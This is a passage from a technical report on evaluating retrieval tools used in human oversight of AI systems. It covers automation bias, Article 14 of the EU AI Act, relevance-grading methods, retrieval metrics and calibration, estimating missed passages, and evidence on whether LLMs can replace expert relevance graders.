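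In the invented example, a longer list would have included Country A's statute, but the reviewer has no reason to ask for one because the top passage seems to settle the question. The reviewer also can't tell from the list whether any of the passages left out are useful.

People can react to missing evidence when they can see that it is missing. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants given three paragraphs rejected more correct answers than those given the whole article. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not let them check all of it. Consistent with this, the three-paragraph group accepted particularly few lists and summaries, which often draw on several parts of an article.

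A distractor can remove this warning sign. If the search had returned nothing about automated scoring, the reviewer would have known that the AI assistant's advice was unsupported, but Country B's act appears to support it fully.

For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were somewhat more accurate than people with three paragraphs, though the difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which retrieved excerpts made people faster but more likely to miss key information. Giving overseers the full document may therefore help, but only when the missing information is in that document.

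A tool might instead estimate how much it has missed. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. An AI agent searches for the passages of a document that covers a topic comprehensively, such as a Wikipedia article. The benchmark measures how much of the document the agent finds and how well it estimates what is still missing. With a reliable estimate, an overseer would know when to keep looking. Such an estimate would be harder to make for a legal question, where no single document contains everything relevant.

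### What an interface can change

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured doubt or checking directly. When a design reduces reliance on wrong answers, it is therefore often unclear whether people checked more or just became more suspicious.

The evidence for particular designs is uneven:

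| Design | What it might help with | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that open inside the tool | Opening passages | High opening rates in Warren and colleagues, but no direct comparison with outside links |
| A general warning that AI can make mistakes | Doubting answers | Weak and mixed effects, according to Blanchard and colleagues |
| A description of where the system tends to fail | Judging passages and noticing gaps | Better detection of errors in one study across three kinds of task |
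| Country and dates beside each passage | Judging passages | Untested, though people asked for source information |
| Labels on near-copies | Recognising repeated text | Untested |
| Similarity scores | Unclear | Untested |
| A message that no adequate source exists | Noticing gaps | Related statements changed behaviour in a study of AI-generated customer profiles |

Showing similarity scores could do harm. Warren and colleagues varied the AI system's stated certainty independently of whether its verdict was correct. Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The study used only eight claims, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. If people respond to similarity scores the same way, the 0.86 beside Country B's act would make them more confident in the wrong law. Developers should probably omit these scores unless they have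 converted them into tested probabilities of relevance.

Displaying the country and dates in force is more promising. A reviewer who sees "Country B" beside the passage does not need to recognise the act to know where it applies. The label would be useful even in a tool that filters by country, in case the filter failed or the reviewer wanted foreign examples. Labels on near-copies could also keep a judge from mistaking repeated text for independent support, though none of these labels would reveal a missing exception.

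The tool could display a message when a search finds nothing adequate, but it would need a way to detect those cases. A similarity threshold would not trigger the message for Country B's act, which scores well. It would be more achievable to use stored information about each passage to report that none of the five results comes from Country A. The tool could also list which countries' laws it had searched and when they were last updated. Such messages cannot guarantee completeness, but the reviewer could use them to decide where to look next.

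Organisations can also change how people work with the tool. Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own view before seeing an AI recommendation, and that organisations assign people with the right expertise and plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. An organisation could test whether overseers notice gaps by occasionally removing a governing provision from the results of a practice case.

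These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and cite early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. *VArify* notes that making people pause encourages reflection but does not show them where retrieval failed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps overseers stay alert to it. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

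Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, so it does not apply to every retrieval tool, but it could matter for one that is itself high-risk or that a provider builds into a high-risk system to support oversight. It does not mention retrieved passages, but an overseer who does not know that a search can miss exceptions arguably does not understand the system's limitations.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act's provision on automation bias requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not expressly require them to prevent it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify users. If a general warning were enough to comply, providers could choose one of the designs with the weakest evidence behind it. They argue for a stricter reading, under which providers would need measures that make the bias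 less likely.

They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The awareness duty falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and that organisation controls workload, training and working conditions. A separate article requires it to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. Even if a provider displayed every passage's country and date, an overseer with two minutes per case might not read them.

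These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including those in education and asylum. For AI built into regulated products under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Enforcement may be difficult even then. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving automation bias requires some idea of what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that with confidence.

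## How to measure the mismatch

Experts can judge whether the passages an overseer received were relevant, even if it is impossible to establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. An organisation can ask experts to grade passages for a sample of queries, then compare the grades with the similarity scores. A published benchmark can't replace this work, because the size of the mismatch depends on the encoder, the collection and the kind of relevance the task requires.

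### Collecting the grades

The queries should come from the tool's logs, in the words that users typed. Generated queries are easier to obtain. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 retrieval setups for a financial news tool at JPMorganChase, and only 27 of its 303 original queries came from real users. A language model that writes a question from a document may include a country or a statutory phrase that a hurried reviewer would leave out, which makes the search look better than it is. A random sample of the logs will contain few of the rare but serious queries, so the organisation should sample and report those separately.

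Next, the experts write down what counts as relevant. One widely used four-point scale comes from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. A passage that seems related to the query but doesn't answer it gets a 1, and only grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant. For an oversight tool, the experts also have to decide whether a passage that refutes a claim counts, which date and country apply, and how to grade an exception that matters only in combination with another provision. Grading a few queries together will show them where the definition is still unclear.

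Experts can't grade a whole collection, so researchers use pooling. They run several retrievers, merge the top results from each and have people grade the merged set. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* explains that pooling assumes a large and varied set of retrievers will find most of the relevant documents. Nelson and colleagues pooled the top 100 results from 11 retrievers, and overlap between the results reduced the number of judgments by about two-thirds.

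The retrievers must be of different kinds. Nelson and colleagues removed the documents that only one family of retrievers had found, treated them as irrelevant, and repeated this for each of six families. This reversed the order of two systems ten times on a collection of COVID-19 research and lowered one system's score by up to 5.5 points out of 100. It caused no reversals on a set of general web questions. A language model had graded these documents, so the figures might differ with expert grades. Retrievers that all rely on embeddings may miss the same exception, and then nobody will grade it, so the pool for an oversight tool should include dense retrieval, BM25, a search that follows citations, and whatever the experts find by their own methods.

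Even a large pool can miss relevant passages. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) examined 25 retrieval systems and found that, on average, 17.1% of their top ten results were relevant passages that the benchmarks had left unlabelled. An organisation that adds a new retriever should therefore have experts grade the retriever's unlabelled results before comparing scores.

The graders should see each passage's country, date and surrounding text, but not its similarity score, its rank or the retriever that found it. Shuffling the passages hides their rank. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, illustrate the danger of such cues with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals from questioners who knew the answers. They argue that legal reviewers who can guess how a document was previously coded make the same kind of mistake, and that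 this can cause unlimited error.

A second expert should independently grade a random sample of the query-passage pairs, perhaps a fifth. Experts disagree often enough that expecting a perfect score is unrealistic. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed an entire collection and another checked the results, recall and precision would each be about 65%. If a majority vote of three experts replaced the first expert's review, both might reach about 75%. A retriever that scores 65% against a single expert may therefore be doing as well as a second expert would. The analyst should keep both original grades even if the experts later settle their differences, because the agreed grades don't show how much the experts disagreed.

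Finally, every result needs a confidence interval. In the bootstrap method, an analyst draws queries at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the metric. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The analyst should draw whole queries rather than individual passages, because passages retrieved for the same query are not independent. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* used this method on 300 queries to compare one of OpenAI's models with dense retrieval. The model found 3.0 percentage points more of the relevant documents in its top five, but the interval ran from just below zero to 6.1 points, so the sample was too small to settle a difference of that size.

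### Four metrics on one invented list

Suppose a search returns ten passages with different similarity scores, and experts grade them from 0 to 2:

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The experts also know of one passage with a grade of 2 that the search missed.

Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant. If grades 1 and 2 both count, two of the first five are relevant, so precision at 5 is 0.40. If only grade 2 counts, it is 0.20. Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first *k* results. Four of the five relevant passages appear in the first ten results, so recall at 10 is 0.80.

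Neither metric changes if the first five results swap places among themselves. The usual metric for order is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i^{*}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *gᵢ* is the grade of the passage at rank *i*, and *gᵢ\** is the grade at that rank in the best possible list. The logarithm reduces the weight of passages further down. For the invented list, the numerator is 1.00 + 0.43 + 0.71 + 0.30 = 2.44. The best list would begin 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, which gives 5.08, so nDCG at 10 is 0.48. This version uses linear gains, so a grade of 2 counts twice as much as a grade of 1. Some software counts it three times as much, which would give 0.46.

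Recall and nDCG both depend on the quality of the pool. If nobody had found the missed passage, recall would have been 1.00 and nDCG 0.58.

An analyst can also separate poor ordering from failure to find passages. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) compares a ranked list with the best possible ordering of the available candidates. Perfectly reordering these ten passages would raise nDCG from 0.48 to 0.83, and reaching 1.0 would also require retrieving the missed passage. A reranker would therefore help more than a wider search by this metric, but the wider search would matter more if the missed passage contained an exception that reversed the answer.

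Kendall's tau-b is a more direct measure of whether scores and grades agree. It considers every pair of passages. A pair is concordant if the passage with the higher score also has the higher grade, and discordant if it has the lower grade. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_s)(C+D+T_g)}}$$

where *Tₛ* is the number of pairs tied only on score and *T_g* the number tied only on grade. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Ten passages make 45 pairs. In the invented list, 15 are concordant, 13 are discordant and 17 are tied on grade, so tau-b is 2 / √(28 × 45), or 0.06.

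A value this close to zero shows that similarity has almost nothing to do with relevance within the top ten results. It doesn't show this for the whole collection, because the search has already used similarity to remove thousands of weak passages. If the experts also graded ten passages from much further down the ranking and gave them all a 0, each relevant passage in the original list would form ten new concordant pairs, and tau-b would rise to 0.37 without any change to the retriever. Correlations from studies with different cut-offs are therefore not comparable. An analyst should include some low-ranked passages to test whether similarity works at all, but use only the results a reviewer sees to test whether the reviewer can rely on their order.

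One list is far too little evidence for any of these metrics. The analyst should calculate tau-b for each query and average the results, since scores for different queries aren't on a common scale. Tau-b is undefined for queries whose passages all have the same grade, so the report should state how many such queries there were.

### What a particular score is worth

A developer who sets a threshold needs to know how often passages with a given score are relevant. The simplest way to find out is to measure precision by score band. The analyst groups the graded pairs by score, for example 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.80, and calculates the share of relevant passages in each group. Narrow bands need many graded pairs. If 14 of the 20 passages in a band are relevant, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

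This check is necessary even for models that are supposed to return probabilities. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each relevance grade. Its vendor promises that the model is calibrated, meaning that passages with a stated probability of 90% are relevant 90% of the time. Among passages that NIST's assessors graded for TREC in 2021, only 66% of those that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. For MiniLM, a small, widely used reranker, the share was 42%.

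A smooth curve can replace the bands. In the most common method, Platt scaling, the estimated probability that a passage with score *s* is relevant is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The analyst chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit the expert grades. Zhuang and colleagues first converted each model's probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and used the result as *s*. They fitted the curve to 2,257 graded pairs from 2019 and applied it unchanged to 2021, when TREC used a new and larger collection. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if relevant, 0 if not), so lower is better. Jev's score fell from 0.213 to 0.147, though the corrected probabilities were still somewhat too high near the top of the scale.

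According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), NIST discourages use of the 2021 collection because it grew so much that pooling became biased. Zhuang and colleagues left out ungraded passages, so missing grades didn't count as errors, but the graded passages may not be typical of what a search returns.

Calibration can't change the ranking, because the curve always rises with the score. Suppose an analyst fits *a* = 20 and *b* = −16 for the tool in the invented example. Country B's act, with a score of 0.86, would get a 77% chance of being relevant, and Country A's statute, with 0.71, would get 14%. Both figures could be accurate averages for passages with those scores and still mislead the reviewer about these two. A tool that displays such probabilities should first filter by country and date, and the analyst should fit the curve to the passages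 that remain.

The labels matter as much as the curve. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a working search engine whose calibration step also accounts for a result's position on the page, which improved its click predictions. In an oversight tool, clicks would be a poor substitute for expert grades because users also click on convincing distractors.

### Why thresholds expire

Encoders score on different scales, so a new encoder needs a new threshold, but fitting a curve for each one removes most of the difference. When Tacheny accepted every sentence pair with a cosine of at least 0.8, the share that people had also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across six encoders. With a separate curve fitted for each encoder, the share ranged from 79% to 86%. People rated how similar the sentences were, so the experiment shows that refitting puts encoders on a common scale, but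 not that the scale measures expert relevance.

Changing the collection can also invalidate a threshold, even if the encoder stays the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of relevant passages and 5% of irrelevant ones. If 20% of the candidates are relevant, 80% of the accepted passages will be relevant. If the organisation then adds a large body of foreign law and only 2% of the candidates are relevant, the share of accepted passages that are relevant falls to about 25%.

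Zhuang and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their fitted curve to four collections on other subjects. Jev's average Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.197 to 0.214. This may be partly because a grade of 1 counted as relevant in these collections, while the curve was fitted to predict grades of 2 or more. A new definition of relevance therefore requires a new threshold.

Probabilities that have passed such a check can replace a fixed number of results. Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off *k* for each query that maximised the expected F1 score:

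$$\text{expected F1}\approx\frac{2\,(p_1+\dots+p_k)}{k+(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$$

Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities of all *n* candidates, in ranked order. If five candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the fraction is 0.60 for one passage, 0.75 for two and 0.72 for three, so the tool would return two. On the 2021 data, Jev had an F1 of 0.638 with this rule, compared with 0.506 when it always returned ten passages. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but in a policy check a missed exception usually does more harm than an extra passage, so the tool should return more passages than this rule selects.

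### Estimating what the search missed

Grades for retrieved passages contain no information about the rest of the collection. Lawyers who must hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit face the same problem, and have long dealt with it by sampling the documents that a review left out. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) call the share of the documents left out that are relevant "elusion".

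Suppose a search leaves 10,000 passages unretrieved, and an expert grades 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the unretrieved passages were relevant, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the expert can be 95% confident that *p* is no higher. But the search could still have missed about 100 relevant passages. If it had retrieved 20, its recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no hits can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

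Experts must grade many documents to estimate recall accurately. According to Yang and colleagues, a five-point margin of error requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the experts would have to grade about 38,500 documents. A random sample of 385 documents in total gives a five-point margin for a simple proportion, but the margin for recall is several times larger. Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors of blurring this distinction.

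Other methods take less work, but each has a weakness. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) lists capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of relevant passages by comparing what two retrievers find. If one finds 20 relevant passages, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five are missing. The calculation assumes that the retrievers miss passages independently. If two encoders tend to miss the same exceptions, the estimate will be too low. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a more elaborate estimate of this kind to decide when reviewers can stop, and reports good results in simulations.

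For legal rules, experts can also list exceptions they know and write down a case where each one applies. The share of these exceptions that the tool finds is a direct estimate of recall for that list. This method takes much less work than random sampling, but experts are more likely to remember well-known exceptions, which the tool may also find more easily.

All these estimates should cover the whole process, including filters and rerankers. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which a keyword filter keeps 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of those, so overall recall is 42%. They also argue that recall was designed for comparing methods and can't establish that a particular review succeeded. An overseer can therefore use a tool's measured recall to decide how far to rely on it in general, but not to conclude that it missed nothing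 in a particular case.

### Metrics for a language model that reads the passages

Precision, recall and nDCG treat every irrelevant passage as equally harmless, but a distractor can mislead a language model. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, designed a metric called UDCG to account for this. It builds on the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues defined, the probability that a model answers from a single passage instead of abstaining. For a relevant passage, this probability is its utility. For an irrelevant one, the utility is the same probability with a minus sign. The score for *k* passages is

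$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{U^{+}+\gamma\,U^{-}}{k}\right)$$

where *U⁺* is the sum of the positive utilities, *U⁻* is the sum of the negative ones, and *σ* is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers set *γ* to 1/3, so a distractor takes away a third of what an equally persuasive relevant passage adds.

Suppose a model receives one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. UDCG is 0.54 if each irrelevant passage has a utility of −0.1, and 0.49 if each has a utility of −0.9. Precision is 0.20 in both cases.

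The paper reports that UDCG's correlation with the accuracy of the final answers was up to 36% higher than that of traditional metrics. Across all 30 combinations of model and dataset in its results, the correlation averaged 0.64 for UDCG, about 18% higher than the 0.54 for nDCG. Plain precision, which ignores the order of the passages, averaged 0.58, so some of UDCG's improvement over nDCG comes from ignoring order. Order matters less to a model that reads all the passages than to a person who starts at the top.

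UDCG needs access to the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Trappolini and colleagues tested it only on questions with verifiable answers and left fact-checking for later work. UDCG also depends on correct relevance labels. If a grader didn't notice that Country B's act was foreign, the act would count as a highly useful passage, and retrieving it would raise the retriever's score.

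Dallaire prefers to report harm separately, as the share of the top *k* passages with low grades, because newer models may be harder to distract. But that share doesn't distinguish harmless passages from misleading ones. Experts could mark each irrelevant passage that a reasonable reader might mistake for an answer.

Schwartz and colleagues asked how much an evaluation loses when nobody knows the total number of relevant documents. They proposed a score that doesn't need it:

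$$T=(1-\alpha)\,n_p-\alpha\,\frac{n_n}{K}$$

Here *n_p* and *n_n* are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents among the *K* retrieved, and *α* sets the balance between them. *T* was compared with nDCG and with the F measure, which combines precision and recall and so requires the total number of relevant documents. A language model wrote an answer from each set of documents and rated the answer from 1 to 5. On most of the datasets, *T* predicted the ratings about as well as F or better, though it did worse on one set of web questions. nDCG had an advantage mainly on research abstracts, when the search returned many more documents than were relevant.

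This helps teams that can't search for misses, but only if they want to predict the average quality of answers. In the invented list, *T* is the same whether or not the missed passage exists. The ratings also came from comparing each answer with one that a model wrote from all the known relevant documents, so missing a passage that wasn't among them couldn't lower the rating.

### Test queries that leave out part of the collection

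An average over queries can mislead when the test queries cover some subjects much better than others. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, express the resulting error as

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{k}(\hat w_k-w_k)\,\mu_k$$

where *μₖ* is the retriever's average score on subject *k*, *ŵₖ* is that subject's share of the test queries, and *wₖ* is its share of real queries. Suppose a retriever scores 0.8 on ordinary employment questions and 0.3 on questions about exemptions. If exemptions make up 10% of the test but 40% of real use, the test average is 0.75 and the true average is 0.60. More test queries with the same mixture would not reduce the error.

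To find such gaps, Klearman and colleagues used a language model to extract the main concepts from each document and grouped related concepts into clusters. In NFCorpus, a medical benchmark, 26 of the 326 clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the queries. One cluster on immune cells had 122 documents but only one query. Clusters with few queries tended to have lower scores on the queries they did receive.

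Which encoder scores higher can depend on the weighting. In repeated random samples of the benchmark's queries, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small beat a rival from Cohere 32% of the time when queries were weighted equally and 63% when clusters were. Neither weighting is automatically correct, because a subject with many documents isn't necessarily one that reviewers ask about often or one where mistakes do serious harm. An organisation with usage logs can estimate how often reviewers ask about each subject, but should still report rare, serious subjects separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

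New queries can cover neglected clusters. Klearman and colleagues generated such queries for NFCorpus and raised the share of clusters with at least one query from 51% to 90%. Language models wrote and checked these queries, so experts should review them before an organisation relies on the results.

### Choosing metrics for each use

The three uses of oversight tools call for different measurements:

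| Use | Main measurements | Error to count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding a claim | Recall among the passages the model receives, and UDCG where output probabilities are available | Passages from the wrong country or date that seem to support the claim |
| Checking conduct against rules | Share of cases for which the tool finds every necessary provision | Missed exceptions, and missed limits on exceptions |
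| Informing a human overseer | Precision and nDCG among the passages people actually open | Queries whose top passage is misleading |

For grounding, recall comes first because a model can't use a passage it never receives. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) notes that recall at *k* on its benchmark sets an upper limit on every later measure of the model's reading. Grounding also needs grades that distinguish support from refutation. A search that returns only supporting passages could have high precision while omitting a court decision against the claim.

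Average recall is a poor measure for policy checks, as the US Code results showed, because a verdict can depend on every provision. For a tool that decides by precedent, such as Xiaohongshu's moderation system, experts should instead judge whether each past case's reasoning applies to the new post. The developers should also calculate precision by score band near the thresholds, where a small change in score can add or remove a vote.

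For human overseers, the cut-off should match the number of passages they usually open. If most of them open only two, precision at 10 mostly measures passages they don't read. Experts should also grade some queries for which the collection contains no adequate passage. Recall is undefined for these queries and many evaluations drop them, but evaluators need them to test whether the tool alerts an overseer when it has found nothing useful.

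## Whether language models can replace expert graders

Expert grading is slow. Four auditors took about a month to grade 812 query-document pairs for NormasTCU, the test collection from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Language models are far quicker and cheaper. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of image search, OpenAI's o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about $6. Microsoft's Bing has used language models to grade search results since late 2022, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024).

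An LLM grader's prompt contains the query, the passage, a definition of each grade and an output format. Fernandes and colleagues gave three models the same scale as the auditors, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (relevant), and warned them that a document is not relevant merely because it mentions similar terms. They used one version of the prompt that required only a grade and another that required a short justification first. Neither version made the grade depend on whether a rule was still in force. Developers of an oversight tool could add that condition, but they would also have to give the model the rules' dates.

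### Correct grades and correct rankings

People who say that LLM graders work may mean that the model grades each passage correctly, or only that its grades rank retrieval systems in the right order. A grader can rank systems correctly even if it misgrades many passages. Suppose it accepts every relevant passage and half of the irrelevant ones. A retriever whose results are 60% relevant would score 80%, and one whose results are 40% relevant would score 70%. The ranking is correct, but three in seven of the passages accepted from the weaker retriever are irrelevant.

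Real graders show the same pattern. In *TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025), a reasoning model studied graded examples and wrote rules for each grade, based on criteria such as accuracy and usefulness. Llama models then graded passages by these rules. Their agreement with human grades was low to moderate, with kappas of about 0.20 to 0.46, but the larger model's grades ranked retrieval systems by nDCG in almost the same order as the human grades did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

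A developer choosing between two encoders may only need grades that rank the encoders correctly. An oversight tool acts on single passages, where grading errors don't average out, so it needs the grades themselves to be correct. Setting similarity thresholds also requires correct grades, because a grader that is too lenient makes every range of similarity scores look more reliable than it is.

### The results on NormasTCU

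The 46 queries in NormasTCU come from the most frequent searches on the court's system, and the researchers rewrote some of them to be more descriptive. The three models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model specialised in Portuguese. Each model graded with two prompts, producing six complete sets of grades in total.

All six sets of model grades were too generous. The auditors graded between 57% and 67% of their pairs irrelevant, while the models graded 26% to 52% irrelevant. On average, a model's grade differed from the auditors' mean grade by 0.46 to 0.66 points on the 0-to-2 scale. If grades of 1 and 2 both count as relevant, 37% of the documents were relevant according to the auditors' combined grades, compared with 74% according to GPT-5 mini's grades with the simple prompt. An organisation relying on those GPT-5 mini grades would have reported twice the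 true precision for these documents.

The models did badly even when the experts agreed with each other. For 360 pairs, every auditor who graded the pair called it irrelevant, but the models agreed on only 48% to 77% of these. This may be partly because the models received only a document's full text, while the auditors started from its title and summary. Asking the models to justify their grades made little difference to the size of their errors.

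Kappa between a model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, which is fair to moderate agreement. Kappa between two auditors ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, so the lowest value was slightly above the highest for a model and an auditor.

Fernandes and colleagues then used each set of grades to rank 15 retrieval systems and compared each ranking with the one from the auditors' combined grades. The table shows Kendall's tau, calculated here over pairs of systems. Rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are commonly considered equivalent, and those below 0.8 noticeably different.

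| Source of the grades | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.94 |
| Two auditors who graded almost every pair | 0.85–0.90 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Two auditors who skipped 87 and 99 pairs | 0.67–0.86 | 0.16–0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77–0.79 |

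The models' rankings were often equivalent to the auditors' on nDCG and reciprocal rank, but never on precision or recall. Each query had only about six or seven relevant documents, so a few documents wrongly accepted as relevant could change recall considerably. Eight of the 15 systems were BM25 with different settings, so the sample is also less varied than it seems. With only 46 queries, most confidence intervals extended below 0.9.

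### The case for replacement

On some measures, the models matched the auditors' combined ranking better than an individual auditor did, but much of this advantage comes from the two auditors who skipped many pairs. In a fairer comparison with the two who graded almost everything, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 still did better than both on reciprocal rank. On nDCG, the best models equalled one auditor and fell slightly behind the other, and on recall both auditors did better than every model. These two auditors also had an advantage because their own grades were part of the combined ranking.

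An organisation that can afford only one expert may therefore get an equally good ranking of retrievers from a model, at least on nDCG or reciprocal rank. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* tested a grader called UMBRELA on systems entered in a 2024 TREC evaluation and concluded that automatic grades could replace manual ones for measuring each system's performance. It found no obvious benefit from adding people to the process.

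### The case against replacement

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute that conclusion using the same data. Across all 75 systems, UMBRELA's ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, but some systems were so weak that any grader could have placed them last. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs. Similar systems are harder for any grader to rank, and people had graded only 27 queries, so a second group of assessors might also have ordered the top systems differently. Even so, developers usually want to compare good systems, and the evidence that language models can replace human graders is much weaker for those comparisons.

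More fundamentally, they argue that an LLM grader is just another reranker, since both read a query and a passage and estimate relevance. If a tool's reranker is the same model as the grader, the tool will get excellent grades whether or not its results help anyone. One team demonstrated the danger by building a system around GPT-4o's relevance grades. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades.

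Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA as its final reranker. The reranking improved the systems' scores by human grades, but it made UMBRELA useless for evaluating the top systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 nDCG by UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. Among the five best systems, tau was −0.40, meaning the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of systems than they agreed on.

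Asking several models to vote would help less than asking several experts, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On NormasTCU, kappa between two sets of model grades ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, although the highest figures compare the same model under two prompts. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) cites a study that also found that LLM graders agree more with one another than with people.

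Mohtadi and Demartini analyzed four older models and found that disagreement with human assessors was concentrated in certain kinds of query, including requests for definitions and questions about policy. One query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation. The assessors accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of particular breathing devices, while the models applied a narrower technical definition and rejected them. The analysis covered only the queries with the most unstable agreement, so it does not show how common the error is. But compliance tools often have to handle terms with their own statutory definitions.

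These models were too strict, while those in NormasTCU were too generous, so developers can't fix the problem by lowering every grade. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) reports both errors on the same Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only about 30% of the highly ranked irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini rejected more than 80% of those irrelevant articles but accepted only 57% to 64% of the relevant ones.

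A correct grade can also rest on the wrong passage. Saha and colleagues asked models to mark the useful text in articles that assessors had already highlighted. In the most precise configurations, the assessors had highlighted only about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini marked. Models had particular trouble when the useful text was a small part of a long article or was split between several places, as a rule and its exception often are.

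### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons treat human grades as correct. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, questioned that assumption after an unexpected result. They argued that embeddings are "short-sighted" because they reward similarity, and that a model able to reason about relevance should rank passages better. But on 9,260 graded pairs from a 2019 TREC collection of web questions, the best language models did only about as well as the embedding models.

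GPT-5.1 had its reasoning turned off, so this was not yet a test of reasoning. The models also gave only whole-number grades from 0 to 3, which left many passages tied, while the embedding scores could separate nearly all of them.

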